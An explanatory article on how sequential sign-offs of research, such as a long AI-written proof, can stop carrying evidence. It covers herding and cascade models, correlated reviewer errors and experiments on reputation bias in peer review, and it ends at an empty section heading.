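# Endorsement cascades when researchers rely on colleagues' sign-off of AI research

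## How later approvals can stop carrying information

An endorsement cascade occurs when people publicly approve a research result one after another, and the later approvers follow the earlier ones regardless of what their own reading suggested, so their approvals add no evidence. Economists have studied the general pattern since the early 1990s, using examples such as shoppers, investors and voters. It can arise in research because no researcher can check everything they rely on, and the problem grows when AI systems produce results too long or too numerous for any one specialist to review in full.

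Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page proof and twenty experts review it one after another. Each spends a few days on it, forms an impression, reads the earlier verdicts, and then posts "correct" or "not correct" without giving reasons. All twenty post "correct". How confident should a twenty-first mathematician, who has not looked at the proof, be that it is correct?

Whether a later sign-off adds information depends on how the researcher reached it. A sign-off, or endorsement, is a researcher's public statement that a result is correct or can be relied on, however much or little they checked it. A private signal is what a person learns from their own examination, before considering anyone else's judgement. Herding is any tendency to move towards earlier judgements, even if the person still gives their own signal some weight. An information cascade is the extreme case, in which each person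 in a series follows the earlier decisions regardless of their own signal. An expert who had doubts and let colleagues' approval settle some of them was herding. If the expert would have approved whether their own signal was favourable or unfavourable, the sign-off adds no information to the earlier ones.

### The sequential model

Two 1992 papers independently explained how later choices can stop carrying information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels their own tip for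 B, so the small prior advantage leads them to choose A too. The third person can work out that the second would have chosen A with either tip. The second choice therefore gives the third person no information, and they face the same decision as the second person did. All hundred people choose A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

In Banerjee's more elaborate formal model, people choose among options along a line, only one of which is right, and some people have no tip. The herd forms in much the same way, once two people have picked the same option.

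Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use an example closer to research. A referee who hears that another journal has already rejected a paper should lean towards rejection, and a referee who hears of two rejections should lean further. Their simplest model applies almost unchanged to the AI-written proof. Before anyone checks the claim, it is equally likely to be true or false. Each checker receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that matches the truth with probability q, where q lies between one half and 1. Given the truth, the signals are independent, so one checker's misreading does not make another's more likely. The checkers decide in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Each checker cares only about being right.

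By Bayes' rule, a favourable signal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by q/(1−q), and an unfavourable one divides them by the same amount, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

The first checker has only a private signal and follows it, so the second checker can infer that signal from the first verdict. If the second checker's own signal agrees, they give the same verdict. If it disagrees, the odds return to even. Suppose for now, as Banerjee does, that a checker facing even odds follows their own signal. Then the first two verdicts reveal the first two signals.

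Now suppose both approved, and the third checker's signal is unfavourable. The third checker's odds are

(q/(1−q))² × (1−q)/q = q/(1−q),

which is more than 1. The claim is still more likely true than false, so the third checker approves. With a favourable signal the third checker would have approved anyway. The fourth checker therefore learns nothing from the third verdict and faces the same two informative approvals with one signal of their own, and so does the fifth, and so on without end. Two rejections at the start lock in rejection in the same way. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel and the third checker starts afresh.

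So the process runs in pairs. A pair is right together with probability q² and wrong together with probability (1−q)². With probability 2q(1−q) it splits and the next pair begins. A cascade starts with the first pair that agrees, and the chance that it is the right cascade is

q² / (q² + (1−q)²).

With q = 0.7, the first two reviewers' own judgments are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A cascade starts when a pair agrees, so it is right with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, however many reviewers there are. Ten pairs in a row would fail to start a cascade less than once in 5,000 tries, so a group of twenty will almost certainly have started one.

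### The worth of twenty approvals

An unbroken run of twenty approvals happens whenever the first two signals are favourable, which has probability 0.49 if the proof is correct and 0.09 if it is wrong. The ratio is about 5.4 to 1, the same as for two independent approvals, so the other eighteen add no evidence. A reader who takes all twenty for separate judgements would raise 7/3 to the twentieth power and get odds of about 23 million to 1.

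If 21 people check a proof without seeing one another's verdicts, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If they check it in sequence and can see the earlier verdicts, the figure stays at 84 per cent, roughly that of a majority of five separate checkers. Twenty separate checkers would split about 14 to 6 on a correct proof and would approve it unanimously less than once in a thousand tries, so unanimity should make the reader suspicious. A 14 to 6 split among separate checkers looks like a controversy, but it favours the proof by nearly 900 to 1, which makes it far better evidence than unanimous approval from people who saw the earlier verdicts.

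The figure of 5.4 to 1 also depends on some favourable assumptions. Bikhchandani and his co-authors let a tied checker flip a coin, so the second approval may hide an unfavourable signal. They also show that if the first checker is known to be slightly better than the rest, the second checker defers at once instead of being tied, and every later verdict rests on a single reading. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, explains that the same thing happens if checking takes any time or effort. After one approval, a second signal could at most bring the second checker to a tie. Since it cannot improve the decision, it is not worth the effort, and the second checker approves without reading. Checking a 400-page proof takes weeks, so this may be the most realistic variant.

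| How the twenty approvals came about (q = 0.7) | Odds that the proof is correct | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody saw another verdict | about 23 million to 1 | almost 1 |
| Visible verdicts, tied checkers follow their own signal | 5.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| Visible verdicts, tied checkers flip a coin | 3.1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| First checker known to be slightly better (0.71) | 2.4 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Checking has a small cost, so only the first checker reads | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 |

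The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration. If every checker were right 95 per cent of the time, two agreeing verdicts would shift the odds by 361 to 1, and the other eighteen would be unnecessary. The problem arises only when individual experts can judge a result no more than roughly, which is probably the case when they have a few days to check 400 pages of unfamiliar argument.

The model also treats the errors in checkers' signals as independent. But experts trained in the same tradition may miss the same gap even if they never see each other's verdicts, as the next section discusses. Their errors overlap even more if they all ask the same AI system for an opinion.

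### Preventing a cascade, or breaking one

Later approvals can stop carrying information because readers see each checker's verdict but not what the checker privately found. If each expert published both ("I approve because five colleagues did, but the estimate in chapter 9 looked wrong to me"), evidence would keep accumulating and later readers would eventually settle on the truth. But according to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, wrong cascades can still form and last forever when each person hears the reasons of only the one person before them. Wrong cascades can also form if asking predecessors for their reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point it becomes easier to follow than to ask.

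Graded verdicts help because a checker who reports "72 per cent likely to be correct" after five approvals reveals something about their own signal, which a bare "correct" would hide. But the scale has to be fine enough. In the survey's model, people choose from evenly spaced marks between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and their penalty is the squared distance from the truth. With only the marks 0 and 1, a first checker whose signal is right with probability q = 0.7 picks the mark that matches their signal and expects a penalty of 0.3. A middle mark of one half guarantees a penalty of 0.25, so the checker chooses it whatever their signal. Everyone after does the same, and the group cascades on "undecided" without pooling any of their signals. Adding an "accept with reservations" box to a referee's form could therefore make matters worse. With five marks instead of three, the eventual root mean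 square error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2, but when signals are very weak (q = 0.51), even 49 marks do no better than three.

Cascades can also be avoided if there is no limit on how strong one person's signal can be. In the worked example, no single reading can shift the odds by more than a factor of 7/3, so once the earlier verdicts favor one answer by more than that, nobody's reading can change a decision. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens without such a limit. Signals are unbounded if, however confident the earlier verdicts have made everyone, there is still some chance that the next person's own evidence outweighs them. According to the 2021 survey, they found that people eventually learn the truth if signals are unbounded, and otherwise may settle permanently on the wrong answer.

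Mathematics looks like a favourable case, because a checker who finds a false step and can exhibit a counterexample to it has evidence that no number of bare approvals can outweigh. But failing to find a flaw in 400 pages is weak evidence that none exists, so unbounded evidence of this kind guards against a wrong run of approvals much better than against a wrong run of rejections. This protection also depends on people continuing to look for errors, and few will spend weeks checking a proof that twenty colleagues have passed. The survey reports that even with unbounded signals, a small fixed amount of effort needed to check is enough to stop the learning.

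A small amount of public evidence can still break a cascade. After the twenty approvals, the odds that the proof is correct are 5.4 to 1. If someone publishes a finding against the proof that is about as reliable as one expert's private reading, the odds drop to 2.3 to 1. A twenty-first checker with an unfavourable signal is now tied and votes "not correct", while one with a favourable signal still approves, so the twenty-first verdict is informative again. The same would be true after two thousand approvals, because only the first two carried information. In the version where tied checkers flip a coin, an even weaker finding is enough, because the second approval may have come from a coin flip. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public evidence affects a queue of a thousand people whose private signals are each right 75 per cent of the time (q = 0.75). With no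 public evidence, the queue ends in the right cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98 per cent.

Public evidence always helps once a cascade is under way, but it can do harm if it is released before anyone has checked the work. If it is slightly more reliable than one checker's own reading, the first checker defers to it and so does everyone after, which means that none of their private readings affect the approvals. This would happen if a company announced that its own staff had verified the proof and outside experts trusted that check a little more than their own few days of reading. A sufficiently careful early check does good, because it is right often enough to make up for the loss of those readings.

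The timing also matters when one checker is known to be better informed. If the expert speaks first, everyone else follows and their own evidence stays hidden, whereas an expert who speaks late can overturn a cascade. At q = 0.7, a late expert's reading must be right more than about 84 per cent of the time to outweigh the run of approvals, and colleagues must know or be able to guess that it is that accurate. They can sometimes guess this from the dissent itself. Callander and Hörner (2009), summarised in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, analysed cases in which a lone dissent after several approvals is a sign of expertise, because a less informed person would have gone along. Some institutions keep senior members from influencing the others by having them vote last. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority,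 and US Navy courts still use a similar order. Researchers usually ask the best-known specialist first.

### Readers who take followers for independent judges

So far, everyone in the model has understood that later verdicts may add no information. Eyster and Rabin (2010) dropped that assumption. In their model, as the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes it, each person believes that every predecessor decided on private evidence alone. People therefore count the early views repeatedly and grow highly confident in conclusions that may be wrong.

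The proof example shows the effect if each checker announces full odds instead of only a verdict, which would prevent a cascade among people who reason correctly. A favourable signal counts as +1, meaning odds of 7/3 that the proof is correct, and an unfavourable signal counts as −1, meaning odds of 3/7. The first two signals are favourable and the next four are unfavourable. The first checker announces +1. The second adds a favourable signal and announces +2. The third treats these announcements as separate evidence, adds them to get 3, subtracts 1 for their own unfavourable signal, and announces +2. The fourth adds 1, 2 and 2, subtracts 1, and announces +4. The fifth announces +8 and the sixth +16, which is about 770,000 to 1 in favour of the proof. The six signals actually total −2, or odds of 5.4 to 1 that the proof is wrong.

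Graded verdicts do not protect readers who treat every approval as independent evidence, and a cascade among such readers is also much less fragile. Someone who knows that twenty approvals are worth only two will reconsider after one contrary finding, but someone who believes they are worth twenty would need twenty such findings to return to even odds. This is arguably the more worrying failure for research. A group that follows for good reasons and knows it is following will drop a bad result quickly, while readers who mistake the following for confirmation will defend it. The laboratory experiments described later bear on how often people make this mistake.

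### Following to protect a reputation

People also follow others for reasons unrelated to the truth. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled managers who copy an earlier manager to look able. Banerjee notes that these managers are rewarded for convincing a superior that they are right, while the people in his own model keep the returns from whatever they choose. Two people are enough to produce a herd in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but nothing goes wrong with only two people in Banerjee's.

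An expert who follows colleagues for information weighs a private doubt against their verdicts and concludes that the proof is probably correct. An expert who follows them for reputation may think it is probably wrong and sign anyway, because an error shared with nineteen respected colleagues does less harm to a reputation than an error made alone. The two sign-offs look identical from outside, but the first expert wants to be right and will reverse on new evidence, while the second will do so only once it is safe to disagree. The pressure on the second expert can also grow with every added name, whereas an information cascade is no harder to overturn after two hundred sign-offs than after two. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues drew this contrast between information cascades and conformity that rests on sanctions, and noted that real cases usually mix the motives.

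Academic rewards also discourage herding, since being first to get something right brings most of the credit. Banerjee added a prize for being first and right to his model, using academia as his example. The prize delays the herd because people with their own signal hold out longer against a growing crowd, but they still join eventually unless the prize is very large. A researcher might reasonably expect fame for finding a flaw in a celebrated proof, but must weigh that against the time it takes and the likelihood, after twenty approvals, that there is no flaw.

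### Good for the follower, costly for the group

Each follower in the basic model makes the best choice given what they know. The third checker, who has an unfavourable signal after two approvals, has a 70 per cent chance of being right by approving and a 30 per cent chance by rejecting. Over the whole queue, checkers who trust only their own reading are right 70 per cent of the time, while those who also weigh earlier verdicts are right up to 84 per cent of the time. Refusing to defer would therefore make checkers less accurate, and in most of science it would also be impossible. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch observe that few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, and that the rest have to accept their colleagues' overall judgement.

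If the third checker had voted "not correct", the fourth would have had three readings to go on instead of two, and the fifth could have had four. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, because the person who joins the herd makes the best choice for themselves but leaves everyone who decides later with less information. Urging experts to think for themselves is therefore unlikely to achieve much, since it asks each of them to be wrong more often to help later checkers.

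His remedy is to keep the first group of people from seeing one another's choices, then publish all the choices together. With 21 isolated checkers at q = 0.7, everyone who comes afterwards can be right about 97 per cent of the time instead of 84. But the nineteen checkers after the first two each lose between 8 and 14 percentage points of accuracy because they can't see earlier verdicts. The remedy also needs someone with the authority to collect verdicts before they become public. A journal editor has that authority over referees, at least until the proof appears online and a well-known person comments on it.

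## What a second approval adds to the first

A list of approvals usually doesn't show who had seen whose verdict. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether laypeople who cannot judge a subject themselves have reason to believe the side with more experts. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as accurate as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a thousand followers give an outsider no more reason for belief than the guru alone. A second approval can therefore add nothing to the first even when both approvers are reliable.

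### Goldman's condition

Suppose two experts, X and Y, have both approved a claim. By Bayes' rule, their approvals multiply the odds that the claim is true by the probability that both would approve it if it were true, divided by the probability that both would approve it if it were false. That ratio splits into two factors. One is the value of X's approval alone. The other is what Y's approval adds:

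P(Y approves, given that X approved and the claim is true) / P(Y approves, given that X approved and the claim is false).

Once X has approved a piece of research, Y's approval is further evidence that the research is sound only if Y is more likely to approve it when it is sound than when it is not. If X and Y are each right 70 per cent of the time and work separately, the ratio of these two probabilities is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If Y approves whatever X approves, the ratio is 1/1, and Y's approval adds nothing. Alexandra (2014) describes relying on such a follower as counting "the same evidence twice".

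Y does not have to copy X every time for this to happen. Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is just as likely to go along with X when the claim is false as when it is true. Someone who picks 40 per cent of what X signs without regard to whether it is correct, and signs that, adds no more than someone who signs all of it. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who rolls a die before each logic problem, copies a classmate's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. If the classmate is right 90 per cent of the time, the student is right about 77 per cent of the time and sometimes disagrees with her, but his answer adds nothing for anyone who has seen hers. Occasional disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer works independently.

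A checker can form their own opinion and still be a reflector. In the sequential model, the third checker reads the proof and forms an opinion, but approves the proof regardless because the two earlier approvals outweigh that opinion. The third checker would have approved the proof whether it was right or wrong, so this approval fails Goldman's condition as completely as a disciple's does.

The condition also explains how a minority can be more reliable than the majority. If ten people approve a proof based on one reading, two others reject it after separate readings, and each of the three readings is 70 per cent reliable, the odds are 7 to 3 that the proof is wrong.

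Goldman describes two ways Y could meet the condition. Y might reach the verdict without X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and approve only after answering them. Goldman thinks outsiders can often assume some such independence among scientists, because scientists are expected to criticise one another.

### Followers who know whom to follow

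In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he holds that a dependent opinion can sometimes add something. Alves and Posselt explain his example in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate. People who trust a particular weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting themselves but good at judging forecasters. If they are, their trust is a reason to believe the forecast.

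A numerical version shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reader does not know how good X is. There is an even chance that X is a strong specialist, who judges such proofs correctly 90 per cent of the time, or a weak one, who does no better than a coin. X is then right 70 per cent of the time on average, so X's approval is worth 7/3, or 2.3 to 1. Y cannot follow the proof but knows the people in the field. Y signs after a strong specialist with probability 0.8 and after a weak one with probability 0.2, and whether the proof is correct has no direct effect on Y's choice. The chance that both approve is

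0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.41 if the proof is correct, and

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 if it is wrong.

Together the approvals are worth 4.6 to 1, almost twice as much as X's alone, although Y never read a line of the proof.

Coady is right that a follower can add evidence, but Goldman's formula gives the same answer. When X has approved a wrong proof, X is more likely to be a weak specialist, whom Y is less likely to follow. As a result, Y signs 59 per cent of the correct proofs that X approves and only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Someone who takes a verdict from X can therefore still pass the test.

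A second follower who judges X separately and equally well raises the odds to 7.1 to 1, but no number of such followers can raise them past 9 to 1, the value of an approval from someone known to be a strong specialist. Followers add nothing if the reader already knows that X is strong, as is probably usual when a famous mathematician approves first. Barnett argues that the useful evidence is Y's good opinion of X, which would be just as useful if Y had fallen ill and never signed.

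In 2013, Jennifer Lackey defended dependent opinions on different grounds. She distinguishes followers who parrot a source from those who, as Barnett reports her view, assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already believe. Followers of the second kind would dissent if something looked wrong, so Lackey argues that their agreement counts as further support for the claim.

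How much a second approval adds depends on how often the second reviewer would notice a mistake. Barnett considers someone who copies an answer but looks it over first, with a 50 per cent chance of finding a mistake if there is one. If Y checks X's work like this and never objects to a correct proof, Y approves all the correct proofs that X approved and half the wrong ones. Y's approval then doubles the odds that the proof is correct, which is close to the factor of 7/3 from a separate review. If Y also objects to one correct proof in ten, the factor is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If Y never objects to a correct proof but finds only one mistake in ten, the factor is about 1.1, and if Y looks everything over but never changes a verdict, it is 1. A reviewer can sincerely intend to object to mistakes and still add almost nothing, if the mistakes are in parts they wouldn't understand.

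Barnett proposes testing all these cases by asking how confidently you could have predicted Y's verdict from X's before you learned it. If you could have been certain, Y's agreement adds nothing. This seems to settle most of the dispute, since the dependent opinions that Coady and Lackey defend could have turned out differently.

### The effective number of checks

With nine or twenty reviewers, nobody can work out all these conditional probabilities. A rougher measure is the effective number of checks, which is the number of independent checks that would give as much information as the correlated ones. A check is independent if its errors are neither shared with the other checks nor caused by them. Survey statisticians make the same correction for interviews with several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers.

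Suppose each of n reviewers gives the proof a numerical score equal to its true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ², one for each reviewer, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent scores would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

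m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For nine reviewers with ρ = 0.2, the effective number of checks is 9/2.6, or about 3.5. With ρ = 0.5, it is 9/5, or 1.8. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. When ρ is positive, each reviewer's error can be split into a part shared by all the reviewers, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that reviewer. Averaging over more reviewers shrinks the individual parts towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

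| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is ρ = 0.5, adding nine more reviewers of the same kind to the first nine raises the effective number of independent reviewers from 1.8 to 1.9. Adding just one reviewer to the first nine raises it to 2.8 if that reviewer's errors are uncorrelated with theirs and the reader gives the new score its proper weight instead of averaging all ten equally.

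The formula assumes that all the reviewers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. That correlation must be between their errors, not their verdicts. As Barnett notes, two reviewers who are each right five times in six will agree at least two thirds of the time simply because both are usually right. Measuring ρ would require many past reviews of results whose truth later became known, and there may be few or none for a new kind of AI-written proof. The figures are better read as a warning about how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a long list of endorsements than as a way to score a particular list.

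The formula also doesn't describe a full cascade. It treats all reviewers alike, so each extra approval adds at least a little, whereas later approvals in a cascade add nothing. Setting ρ to about 0.47 makes twenty approvals worth two checks, but it also makes the first two approvals worth only 1.4 checks, even though they are fully independent. To work out what each approval in a cascade adds, the reader has to know who decided first.

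### Majorities that share a blind spot

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classical result for yes-or-no verdicts. It assumes that voters are equally accurate, that each is more likely than not to be right, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If nine independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time.

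Now suppose the nine still work alone, but a quarter of the proofs contain something that misleads people with the usual training. Each reviewer judges 40 per cent of those proofs correctly and 80 per cent of the ordinary ones. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between any two reviewers is only about 0.14, but the majority of nine is now right about 80 per cent of the time instead of 90. With 99 reviewers the figure drops below 76 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to be right about the ordinary proofs but also more likely to be wrong about the misleading ones.

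Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) extended the theorem to votes that are not independent, and showed that a majority still does better than its average member if the average correlation is low enough. The large panel in the example does better, at 75 per cent against 70 for a single reviewer. But if 40 per cent of the proofs were misleading, and reviewers were right about 90 per cent of the ordinary ones, each reviewer would still be right 70 per cent of the time, while a very large panel would be right only 60 per cent of the time, less often than one reviewer chosen at random.

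### Where shared errors come from

Two reviewers' approvals are most obviously correlated when one reviewer follows the other, and this is the only source of correlation that keeping them apart removes. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a reader may treat experts' opinions as independent and so go by how many experts agree. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often taken their views from a third person, even if neither has influenced the other.

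Common training can lead people across a whole discipline to make the same mistakes. Goldman observes that authorities award credentials to candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that those authorities consider fundamental. Reviewers chosen for their credentials will therefore tend to share any mistakes their teachers made. They will still catch ordinary errors, which may well be most errors.

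Reviewers can also rely on the same tool or summary. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge that a chicken is male from the way it struts, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Their agreement is worth no more than one person's verdict, even if they learned the method separately and never met. This is also a counterexample to Lackey's suggestion that worthless agreement comes only from people who parrot others and are not competent judges, since everyone in the example is rational and competent.

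An AI-written review that every referee reads before starting may work in the same way. It is a shared signal, so it should count as evidence only once. Referees add evidence of their own if they test the review against the proof rather than just restate it. Using different AI systems helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure how much their mistakes differ.

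The party that wants the approval may also choose the reviewers. Suppose a company sends a proof to thirty specialists who work separately and are each right 70 per cent of the time, and then announces nine approvals. If those nine were the only reviewers, their approvals would multiply the odds that the proof is correct by about 2,000. But if the proof were wrong, an average of nine in thirty reviewers would approve it by mistake. The company could find at least nine approvals for a wrong proof about 57 per cent of the time, and for a correct one almost always, so the announcement multiplies the odds by less than 2. One approval from a reviewer the company had not selected would be better evidence.

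Choosing reviewers who are likely to be sympathetic has a similar effect, even if nobody hides a refusal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may be due to which drugs the companies chose to study.

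Finally, reviewers may all check the same easy part. Suppose nine people each read 100 pages of a 400-page proof and would spot any error there, and that a wrong proof has one error, equally likely to be on any page. If all nine read the first 100 pages, they find the error a quarter of the time, as often as one reviewer would alone, and their nine approvals multiply the odds that the proof is correct by 1.3. If each reads 100 pages chosen at random, together they find the error more than 92 per cent of the time, and their approvals multiply the odds by 13. Four reviewers could cover the whole proof by dividing it up. Reviewers with only a few days probably start at the beginning or go to the part nearest their own work.

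### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider cannot observe how often a reviewer would approve a false claim, but some facts about the sign-off are directly relevant, including what the reviewer read. If the reviewer writes "I checked chapters 6 to 9 line by line and skimmed the rest" instead of just "correct", a reader can tell which errors the approval rules out and whether it overlaps with someone else's.

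The value of a second approval also depends on when the reviewer formed their opinion. An opinion written down before the reviewer saw any other verdict can count separately, even if it appears last. An opinion formed after five approvals may still be worth something, but the reader needs to know what the reviewer would have done if they had found a problem. The reviewer should also name any help they had, such as the authors' slides, a conversation with an earlier reviewer or a report from a particular AI system, because two approvals that rely on the same report are only partly independent.

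Of the facts about an approval, outsiders are least likely to learn whether a refusal would have become public. If a reviewer who found a gap would have told only the authors, or stopped answering emails, readers can't tell how many reviewers the published approvals were selected from. A list of everyone who agreed to review the proof, posted before they began, would let readers count those who never reported. Some of them would only have run out of time, so the count would be an upper limit on how many had doubts.

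## Experiments on whether people follow earlier judgements

In the sequential model, a checker who disagrees with two earlier approvals signs anyway. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether real people do this, using draws from an urn in place of proofs. The experimenters used one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant privately saw one draw, guessed the urn knowing any earlier guesses, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses were lopsided enough to outweigh a participant's own draw, and other laboratories have since reproduced the result.

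A run of matching guesses is weaker evidence that participants follow earlier guesses than it seems. If each draw points to the right urn two times in three, then after two correct guesses, a third participant who relies only on their own draw will still repeat those guesses two times in three. Only the guesses of participants whose own draw contradicts the run can show whether anyone is following. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people in such runs work out the odds. They found little evidence that people do, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained the guesses much better than Bayes' rule did.

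### How far people trust their own signal

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 of these experiments. This gave him enough guesses to estimate which choice paid better in each situation, taking into account the mistakes that earlier players made. When players would have done better to follow the others against their own draw, they failed to do so in most cases. In the 2008 version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that they earned 53 per cent of the possible payoffs in those situations, only slightly more than random guessing would have earned them. The average player went against their own draw only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas someone who wants to be right should do so at anything above even odds.

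The exact threshold is disputed. In a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the draws from the data, even though the experimenters had publicly announced it. They argued that his test can therefore indicate irrational play where there is none.

If Weizsäcker's figure is roughly right, people are less accurate than they could be, but those who come after them benefit. Take draws that are right two times in three. A player whose draw contradicts two matching guesses faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 against it, so the average player would still hold out, with a one in three chance of being right instead of two in three. If everyone held out at that point and knew that the others did too, a cascade would start only when one side led by three signals instead of two. The chance that it was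 the right cascade would rise from 4/5 to

q³ / (q³ + (1−q)³) = 8/9.

That is a real gain, but a run of twenty approvals would still be worth only three independent ones.

People also differ in how much they defer, and if a few never do, later approvals still carry some information. Suppose that after the first two approvals, one checker in five always votes according to their own reading and the rest always follow the earlier approvals. If each reading is right two times in three, a correct claim gets each further approval with probability 0.93 and a wrong one with probability 0.87, so each approval multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by about 1.08. Eighteen more approvals multiply those odds by 3.8, slightly less than two independent approvals would. All twenty are worth about four independent checks. The basic model may therefore understate the value of long lists of sign-offs,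 though perhaps not by much.

The urn experiments provide less evidence about the error that Eyster and Rabin modelled, in which people treat every earlier verdict as independent. After five matching guesses, a player who made that error would still put the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of the others' urn after drawing a ball that pointed to the other one, and so should almost never guess against them. Players often do so even when following would earn them more, so double counting alone can't explain their behaviour. But people may double-count their colleagues' judgements and also give extra weight to their own. A guess doesn't show how confident the player is, and after a long run of matching guesses, a player who allows for copying should make the same guess as one who doesn't.

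### One manuscript under different names

Participants in urn experiments aren't famous, but researchers usually know whose work they are reading. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua wrote a finance paper and submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. They and four colleagues then used it in an experiment. *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*, a news report on the study, states that the team invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and that Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar while Inoua had 42.

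In *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), referees saw the same manuscript with only the name of Smith, a prominent researcher, with only the name of Inoua, a novice, or with no name. Of the referees who saw Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation showed Smith's name.

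These differences compound when an editor asks several people. If three referees judge separately at these rates, the chance that none recommends rejection is 46 per cent under Smith's name, 14 per cent with no name and 4 per cent under Inoua's. The text was identical in every case, but an outsider who learned only that three referees had let the paper through would take that as three separate readings of the text.

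Some of the gap is reasonable, because an author's record is evidence, and a referee who can't check every step has some reason to trust Smith's steps more. But an editor already knows who wrote the paper and asks for a report to learn what the referee found in it. If three referees each let Smith's reputation improve their verdict, and the editor then counts three favourable reports, the editor has counted the same reputation three times.

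In a model by Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, readers trust in this way because their attention is scarce. A correct result is worth V to a reader, an incorrect one does damage D, and checking a paper takes effort c. An author's reputation ρ is the probability that their paper is correct. Checking a paper beats ignoring it when ρV is at least c, and beats trusting it unread when (1−ρ)D is at least c. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.3, readers ignore authors whose reputation is below 0.3, trust those at 0.85 or above, and check only the ones in between. If c rises to 0.6, they check only authors between 0.6 and 0.7. Kuhle expects AI to have a similar effect if it reduces the effort of writing papers faster than the effort of checking them, because readers then have more papers to get through in the same time. He sees the same pattern in the experiment by Huber and colleagues. The match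 is loose, because readers in his model either check perfectly or not at all, while the referees in the experiment had all agreed to review the paper.

One finance manuscript, whose two authors differed unusually widely in prominence, can't establish how large the effect of a name usually is. A medical experiment points in the same direction. Henry reports in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* that Kanu Okike and colleagues sent one mock manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal, naming the authors to half of them, and concluded that hiding names could reduce bias. Both experiments varied what reviewers knew about the author. Neither tested whether a famous colleague's approval would sway other reviewers as strongly as a famous colleague's authorship, though it might.

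### Scores from invented colleagues

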